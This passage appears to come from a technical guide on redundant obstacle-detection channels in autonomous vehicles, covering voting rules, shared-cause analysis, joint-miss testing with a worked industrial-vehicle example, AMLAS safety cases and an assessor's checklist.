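| Fall back to another controller | The controller does not rely on the disputed output and can still recover |

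Stopping requires a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. A factory robot can usually stop where it is. A car can stop in a traffic jam, but stopping in a fast lane may cause a collision.

There is often too little time to hand control to a person. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car travels about 167 metres before they do. In Werling and colleagues' example, the driver takes over in heavy rain or when a component fails, which the car can often detect before it meets an obstacle. If the driver cannot take over, the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. For an obstacle close ahead, the car brakes automatically.

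A fallback controller must be ready before a disagreement occurs. BMW's system can switch to a safe fallback path if at least two sensor channels detect that the vehicle is breaking a safety constraint. As with Simplex, the switch has to happen while the vehicle can still recover.

A system can also respond in stages. The vehicle slows down if one channel detects an obstacle and makes an emergency stop if a second channel confirms it. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Slowing down after a single detection therefore gives some protection when only one channel is right, but it also makes the vehicle slow down more often.

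A staged response would improve an example in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025). Four modules in a car identify an object as a plastic bag, a fifth identifies it as a person, and the car follows the majority and drives on. That is the right decision only if the fifth module is wrong. If the fifth is the only module with a sensor that can distinguish a person from a bag, the car will hit someone. Slowing down would do little harm in either case.

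Developers also need to decide what happens when a channel stops working. *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation* (2013) describes control systems that exclude a failed unit and continue with the other two, which must agree. If each channel misses 1% of obstacles independently, requiring both remaining channels to call for braking raises the miss rate to about 2 in 100, from 3 in 10,000 when any two of three channels could apply the brakes. Letting either remaining channel apply the brakes reduces the miss rate to 1 in 10,000 but causes more false alarms.

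### Timing differences and faults in the voter

Channels that are all correct may still disagree because they describe different moments. A car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second, so a camera and a lidar that measure a tenth of a second apart will report different distances to the same stationary object. The system can use time stamps to correct for this. It can also run the channels in lock-step, so that they all process data from the same moment and wait for each other, but then the slowest channel delays the decision.

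The voting rule also determines how quickly the vehicle brakes. If the three channels detect an obstacle after 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 seconds, the vehicle brakes after 0.2 seconds under the any-one rule, 0.3 under the any-two rule and 0.9 under the all-three rule. The voter therefore needs a deadline for answers and a rule for whether a missing answer counts as a call to brake. It also needs a limit on how long each call remains valid. If the limit is too short, two correct detections may never count together, and if it is too long, two unrelated false alarms may trigger the brakes.

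A fault in the voter can defeat every channel at once. If the three channels cause 12 failures in 10,000 demands and the voter fails on one demand in 1,000, the total rises to about 22 in 10,000. Werling and colleagues assume that their voter works as specified because it is simple, and Wen and colleagues assume that theirs is free of faults, but both assumptions need evidence. A few lines of code that count calls to brake are a good candidate for formal proof, but code that matches boxes or combines confidence scores is more complicated and harder to specify.

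Designers can remove the single voter by having the channels exchange their answers and vote separately. But a faulty channel could send different answers to different channels, causing the healthy ones to reach different decisions. Under the standard result that deVadoss and Artzt use, guaranteeing agreement despite *f* channels that behave arbitrarily requires 3*f* + 1 channels, or four to tolerate one faulty channel. The guarantee holds only if no more than *f* channels are faulty. If three of four models get a difficult image wrong, the channels can follow the protocol correctly and still agree on the wrong answer.

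deVadoss and Artzt also suggest restarting or replacing a module that is often outvoted. Like the periodic restoration described earlier, this cannot correct a learned mistake. The developer should first find out who was right, because the outvoted channel may be the one that detects what the others miss.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

If every channel wrongly reports a clear road, the voter has no disagreement to respond to. Nagao and Machida note that no voting strategy can recover from an error that all the models share. Under the any-two rule, two models that make the same error can outvote a correct third, although the disagreement is at least recorded.

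*SafeDSE* (2026), which includes a catalogue of safety architectures, therefore lists a separate condition that two channels comparing their outputs must not share a systematic fault.

A low rate of disagreement can therefore be misleading. Suppose a developer collects the images on which model B disagreed with model A, labels them with A's answers and retrains B on them. The models will disagree less often, but B will have learned A's mistakes. To find errors that the channels share, the developer needs information from outside the vote, such as readings from a separate sensor, checked recordings or reports of collisions and near misses.

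## Testing the redundancy claim and writing it into the safety case

A voter cannot detect an error that all its channels share, so the developer has to measure how often the channels fail together before the system goes into service. The developer first lists the causes that could make the channels fail together, runs the channels on the same demands, counts the coincident failures and puts an upper bound on their rate. They then examine each coincident failure, test the channels with injected faults and under harsh conditions, and record the result in the safety case, along with any doubts that could invalidate it.

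This section uses an invented example throughout, a driverless vehicle that carries goods around an industrial site and brakes if either a camera model or a rule-based lidar detector reports an obstacle. The target is that both detectors miss the obstacle on no more than one demand in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This would be far too lenient for a car on a public road, but the vehicle moves slowly and has a bumper that cuts the power on contact.

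### Listing what the channels share

The list comes first because it determines what the test must include. It should contain everything the developer did not deliberately make different between the channels.

| Possible shared cause | What the developer finds in the example |
|---|---|
| Data | Engineers tuned the lidar rules on the same journeys that supplied the camera's training images |
| Labels | Both teams used one set of labels, so both inherit whatever the labellers overlooked |
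| Sensors | Fog and dirt can degrade both |
| Requirements | Both specifications ignore objects less than 20 centimetres high |
| Hardware | The sensors share a power supply, a clock and a mounting bracket |
| Suppliers | One contractor calibrates both sensors |

For the sensors, a developer can start from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which lists the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin. Rain, snow, dust and dirt on the sensor's window can degrade all three. Fog and loose mountings affect cameras and lidar.

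The sensors may also cover different areas. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that perception can remain available overall while becoming inadequate in one region around the vehicle. If the lidar does not cover the strip beside the rear wheels, the vehicle has only one channel there. Demands in that strip should stay in the test and count as lidar misses.

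Backup software belongs on the list too. Bloomfield and colleagues, in guidance published by the University of York, cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were not diverse.

### Running both channels on the same demands

As in the BMW example, testing each channel separately would take far fewer demands than testing them together if the channels failed independently. Each channel could then miss one demand in 32 and the pair would still meet the target. By the rule of three, showing that a channel meets this rate takes about 95 demands without a miss, while a joint test needs about 3,000.

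But *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found that neural networks doing the same task can make correlated errors. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation, but not enough to achieve the saving. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a function works as designed but not well enough, also discusses lower test targets for redundant channels. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers may use the lower targets only if the channels share no failure modes.

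The developer should write down what counts as a demand, what counts as a miss, and the pass mark before the test. At 95% confidence, the pair passes a test of 10,000 demands with up to four joint misses. At 67% confidence, which an example in ISO 21448 uses, it would pass with up to seven. If the test produced six joint misses, a team that had not already set the confidence level could pass the pair by choosing 67%.

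Four conditions make the count meaningful:

- Both channels receive the same scene at the same moment, from sensors in their final positions.
- Testers run the versions that will go into service. A team may have to compress a model to fit the vehicle's computer, which can make it less accurate. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, therefore repeat the verification on the final hardware.
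- Someone knows where the obstacles are without relying on either channel. If testers find obstacles by collecting everything that the channels report, they will never learn of one that both missed. Staged obstacles solve this, as do labellers who cannot see the channels' outputs.
- The people who train the model have never seen the test demands.

Paterson and colleagues also recommend including difficult but realistic cases in the verification set. The developer then has to weight these cases or keep them separate from the representative ones. The 10,000 demands in the example are representative.

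| | Lidar detects | Lidar misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detects | 9,712 | 188 | 9,900 |
| Camera misses | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

In 10,000 demands, the camera misses 1% and the lidar 2%. If these misses were independent, we would expect 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 joint misses, but there are 12. A count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one test in 500,000. But the correlation between the two channels' misses is only 0.07, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as negligible.

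The test produced 12 joint misses in 10,000 demands, so the estimated joint miss rate is 1.2 in 1,000, already above the target. The 95% upper bound is about 1.9 in 1,000, so the claim fails. At that rate, a test of this size would produce 12 or fewer joint misses only 5% of the time.

### Examining each joint miss

Someone now has to look at all 12 recordings. Eleven of them turn out to be in fog, so the developer splits the results.

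| Condition | Demands | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Prediction if independent within the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 600 | 50 | 110 | 11 | 9.2 |
| No fog | 9,400 | 50 | 90 | 1 | 0.5 |

Within each condition, the channels fail together about as often as they would if their failures were independent. Nearly all of the excess joint failures come from fog, which makes demands harder for both channels. Eckhardt and Lee described this pattern for handwritten programs, and here it appears between a neural network and a set of rules that share no code.

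The remaining joint miss involved a person in dark clothing at dusk. The camera had too little light, and dark materials reflect little laser energy, a weakness that Possenti and colleagues list for lidar. Both channels missed the person because of two unrelated weaknesses rather than a single fault, which is why a beta factor taken from a hardware checklist cannot replace the count.

### Injecting faults and harsh conditions

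Ten thousand ordinary demands may not include a muddy lens or a loose bracket, so testers have to create these conditions. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds faults to recorded sensor data. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each fault has four levels of severity, and the software labels every altered frame. Paterson and colleagues describe a similar test for a stop-sign detector, in which engineers increase the fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement.

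A redundancy test must expose both sensors to the same condition at the same time. If a tester adds thick fog to the camera images but thin fog to the lidar data from the same scene, the sensors become less likely to miss an object together, and the pair looks more diverse than it is.

In the example, the tester adds fog in steps to clear recordings and finds that joint misses start to rise when visibility drops below about 100 metres. The tester also stops the shared clock, and both channels stop responding while the vehicle keeps moving. The developer therefore fits separate clocks and makes the vehicle brake whenever a channel stops responding.

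Fault-injection results cannot be used to estimate the failure rate, because the tester decided how often each fault occurred. In the York guidance, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the known limits of fault-injection experiments on redundant software may apply to vehicles too. An injected fault that defeats both channels reveals a real weakness, but if none does, the pair has been shown to withstand only the faults that someone thought to inject.

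### Excluding fog and testing again

The developer could add radar or improve the camera model, but decides instead to narrow the operational design domain so that the vehicle does not operate when visibility is below 150 metres.

Deleting the 600 foggy demands from the first test would bias the result, because the developer excluded fog in response to the failures there. The other 9,400 demands contain one joint miss, which would give an upper bound of about 0.5 in 1,000 and a pass. But any 12 failures probably have something in common if people check enough conditions, such as wet ground, low sun or the day of the week. Removing them afterwards would let almost any system pass. Only fresh demands can show whether fog was the real explanation.

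The developer therefore collects 10,000 new demands under the new limit, and both channels miss the same one. The upper bound on the pair's failure rate is about 0.47 in 1,000, so the pair meets the target.

Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a failed test gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck. Running new tests does the same. A pair whose true joint miss rate is exactly one in 1,000 has about a 3% chance of passing a test of 10,000 demands, but a 26% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The safety case should therefore report every attempt, including any that failed.

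### Relying on a fog detector

The claim now depends on the vehicle's ability to recognise fog. If people selected the fresh demands by eye from clear-weather recordings, the test contains none of the fog that the detector will miss in service, and the developer has to estimate the effect of that missed fog separately.

In the first test, both channels missed 11 of 600 foggy demands, which gives an upper bound of about 3%. Suppose the detector overlooks 28% of foggy demands. For every 9,400 clear demands, the vehicle would then meet 168 in fog. At the upper bounds, both channels would miss about 4.5 of the clear demands and 5.1 of the foggy ones, or 9.6 of 9,568 in total. That is almost exactly the target of one in 1,000, so the pair could still meet it if the detector overlooked about a quarter of foggy demands. Combining two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence, by a rule that Betschinske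 and colleagues cite from ISO 21448. A developer who wants 95% overall could use 97.5% for each bound.

This margin is less secure than it looks because it assumes the fog the detector misses is no worse than average. If the detector judges visibility from the same camera, it may fail on the same images as the obstacle model. In the worst case, it misses all 11 demands on which both channels failed, and excluding fog achieves nothing. In their safety case templates, Bloomfield and colleagues likewise call for an analysis of whether a sensor and its guard are separate enough, since similar inputs could make both fail. A visibility meter on the site would be more independent of the obstacle model than the camera is, but a single meter could miss a bank of fog at the other end of the site.

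A better test uses the fog detector to select the demands. The developer runs the detector on every recording, in all weather, and tests the two channels whenever it would have allowed the vehicle to drive. The test then includes any fog the detector misses, so the upper bound also covers the detector's errors.

The exclusion also reduces working time. If the vehicle is scheduled for 4,000 hours a year and there is fog for 6% of them, it loses 240 hours. A detector that wrongly reports fog in 1% of the clear hours takes away another 38, for a total loss of about 7%. The lost hours will be clustered, perhaps over several mornings in a row. If the site sends out human drivers on those mornings, the ALARP comparison has to include the risk of people driving in fog. The vehicle also needs somewhere safe to stop when fog arrives during a journey.

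### Laying out the argument

Paterson and colleagues describe a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Researchers at the University of York developed it to produce the safety case for a learned component while the component is being built. It has six stages, each with a standard pattern of argument to fill in.

| AMLAS stage | What the developer records for the camera model |
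|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Its role, the site, the lidar channel and the safety requirements that the model must meet |
| 2. Requirements | Those requirements as measurable limits, over stated ranges of rain, light and visibility |
| 3. Data | Separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, with reasons why each is adequate |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, the training choices and the reasons for them |
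| 5. Verification | Results on data that the development team has not used |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the vehicle's computer, assumptions about its use, and the monitors that check them |

The lidar affects the first stage. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that redundancy from conventional parts may reduce what the developer has to prove about the learned component. The developer might allow the camera model to miss one demand in 100 with the lidar beside it, but only one in 1,000 without it.

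That relaxed limit is not enough, because it does not restrict which demands the camera misses. The demands that matter most are the ones the lidar misses, so the developer should also limit the camera's misses on these. If the lidar misses 2% of demands, the camera may miss no more than 5% of that 2%, so that both miss at most one demand in 1,000 (0.02 × 0.05). In the first test, the camera missed 12 of the 200 demands the lidar missed, or 6%, which is over the limit.

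AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the claim about the pair belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues suit this level. They record claims, evidence and "defeaters", which are doubts that could undermine a claim. A defeater may be a reason to think the claim is false, such as a collision with an obstacle that both channels missed in clear weather, or a reason to distrust its support, such as fresh demands that all came from one summer.

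The top claim in the example is that both channels miss no more than one demand in 1,000 when visibility is at least 150 metres. Four narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The joint miss rate is below the target | One joint miss in 10,000 fresh demands, and the full record of the failed first test | Many demands came from the same few journeys |
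| The testers noticed every joint miss | Staged obstacles, and labels from people who could not see the outputs | The labellers could not see people in dark clothing either |
| The vehicle does not operate in fog | A separate test of the fog detector, including patchy fog | The detector uses the same camera as the obstacle model |
| The vehicle runs what the testers tested | Version records for both channels, the fog detector and the braking logic | A supplier updates the lidar's internal software without telling anyone |

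A developer who answers a doubt should keep it in the record with the answer, because a later change may revive it.

In one of the templates' sample claims, two detectors that each find 85% of objects both miss a vehicle 2% of the time, and the supporting evidence is an analysis showing that their failures are independent. In the vehicle example, a figure calculated that way would have been too low by a factor of six. The templates also include a sounder approach, which is to justify a level of dependence and allow for it. Claiming the measured rate at which both detectors miss is simpler still and requires no claim of independence.

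Neither method provides an obvious place to explain why the vehicle uses machine learning at all. The log in AMLAS's fourth stage records why the team chose this type of model, but by then the team is already building a learned component. In the first stage, the team deliberately states the safety requirement without naming a technology. The closest fit is the ALARP argument in the templates, which calls for analysing the trade-offs between possible controls. The comparison with conventional alternatives should go there, with references to it from the AMLAS scope and the model log. In the example, the comparison would have to show why a second conventional detector could not do the camera's job.

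### Retraining one channel

When the developer retrains the camera model, the old joint miss rate no longer applies, even if the new model is better on average. If its new errors fall on demands that the lidar misses, the pair becomes less safe.

Two channels can make the same mistakes if one is trained on the other's outputs. To save money, for example, a developer might use the lidar's detections to label new camera images automatically. These invented figures show what could happen over 10,000 demands.

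| | Before retraining | After retraining on lidar labels |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 55 | 40 |
| Lidar misses | 90 | 90 |
| Only one channel misses | 143 | 106 |
| Both miss | 1 | 12 |

The camera misses fewer obstacles and the channels disagree less often, but the upper bound on the joint miss rate is back at 1.9 in 1,000. A team that tracked only the first two figures would approve the update. Exchanging labels in both directions, or training two models on their combined output, would reduce diversity further. Developers can still use one channel to find images worth labelling, as long as the person labelling them cannot see that channel's output.

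After each retraining, the developer should:

1. Update the list of shared causes, including where the new images and labels came from.
2. Run the new model on stored recordings of the lidar's misses. A joint miss can occur only where the lidar fails, so these few hundred recordings quickly expose a bad update.
3. Repeat the joint test on demands that no one has used for development, and the tests with injected faults.
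4. Retest the fog detector if it shares any part of the retrained model.
5. Repeat the AMLAS deployment stage and update the safety case.

The developer does not need to repeat the analysis of the lidar code if nothing in it has changed. The joint test can also be shorter, since 3,000 demands without a joint miss would meet the target. But a pair with a true joint-miss rate of one in 10,000 would have a 26% chance of failing it.

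The templates recommend releasing an update to a few vehicles first. The fleet then runs mixed versions for a while, and the developer has to show that they are safe together. Delay can be dangerous if the update corrects a serious fault, so the safety case should weigh the risk of not updating.

### Logging disagreements in service

In the fresh test, there were 143 demands out of 10,000 on which one channel missed an obstacle that the other detected. If each vehicle meets 20 demands a day, that is about two disagreements per vehicle each week, few enough for people to review. After each disagreement, the vehicle should save the raw data from both sensors, the software versions, the visibility and what the vehicle did. A reviewer then decides which channel was right, since a disagreement may be a false alarm in one channel rather than a miss in the other.

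A rising rate may mean that a sensor is wearing out, while a falling rate may mean that the channels have started to make the same mistakes.

The log cannot contain joint misses, and analysts cannot reliably infer their number from the disagreements. In the first test, the camera alone detected 188 obstacles, the lidar alone detected 88, and both detected 9,712. An analyst who assumed that the two channels miss obstacles independently would estimate 188 × 88 / 9,712, or about 1.7 joint misses, but there were 12. To find joint misses in service, the operator has to check other sources, such as every activation of the bumper, reports from people on the site, and a random sample of recordings in which neither channel detected anything.

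Paterson and colleagues distinguish this kind of checking against existing requirements from a slower review of whether the requirements are still right. When a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, its developers found that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. No one had listed that hazard, so they revisited the hazard analysis. For the vehicle, a similar review might find that the site has started using low trailers, which both channels ignore because both specifications exclude low objects.

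### An assessor's checklist

Any one of the first three faults below justifies rejecting the claim, because it means the developer has not measured joint failures.

| Fault in the claim | What the assessor should ask for |
|---|---|
| The case multiplies the channels' separate failure rates | The number of demands on which both failed |
| The channels faced different demands, or the results give only totals | The result of every demand for every channel |
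| The channels' own outputs supplied the correct answers | An explanation of how testers would have learned of an obstacle that both missed |
| The test counts video frames as demands | The number of separate obstacles, journeys and days |
| The team chose the pass mark after seeing the results | A dated test plan |
| The team removed difficult cases, or tested repeatedly until the pair passed | Every attempt, with a reason for each exclusion |
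| The case uses injected faults to support a failure rate | The rate on representative demands alone |
| The claim excludes a condition that the system cannot reliably recognise | Tests of the detector on the demands that defeated both channels |
| One channel cannot act without the other | A demonstration that each channel can apply the brakes with the other switched off |
| The joint rate leaves out parts that both channels need | Failure rates for the voter, the power supply and the brakes |
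| One channel has changed since the test | The versions now in service, compared with those in the test record |
| The case cites rare disagreement as evidence of safety | A review of cases in which the channels agreed |
| The case justifies the redundancy but not the machine learning | The same test with a conventional detector in place of the learned one |
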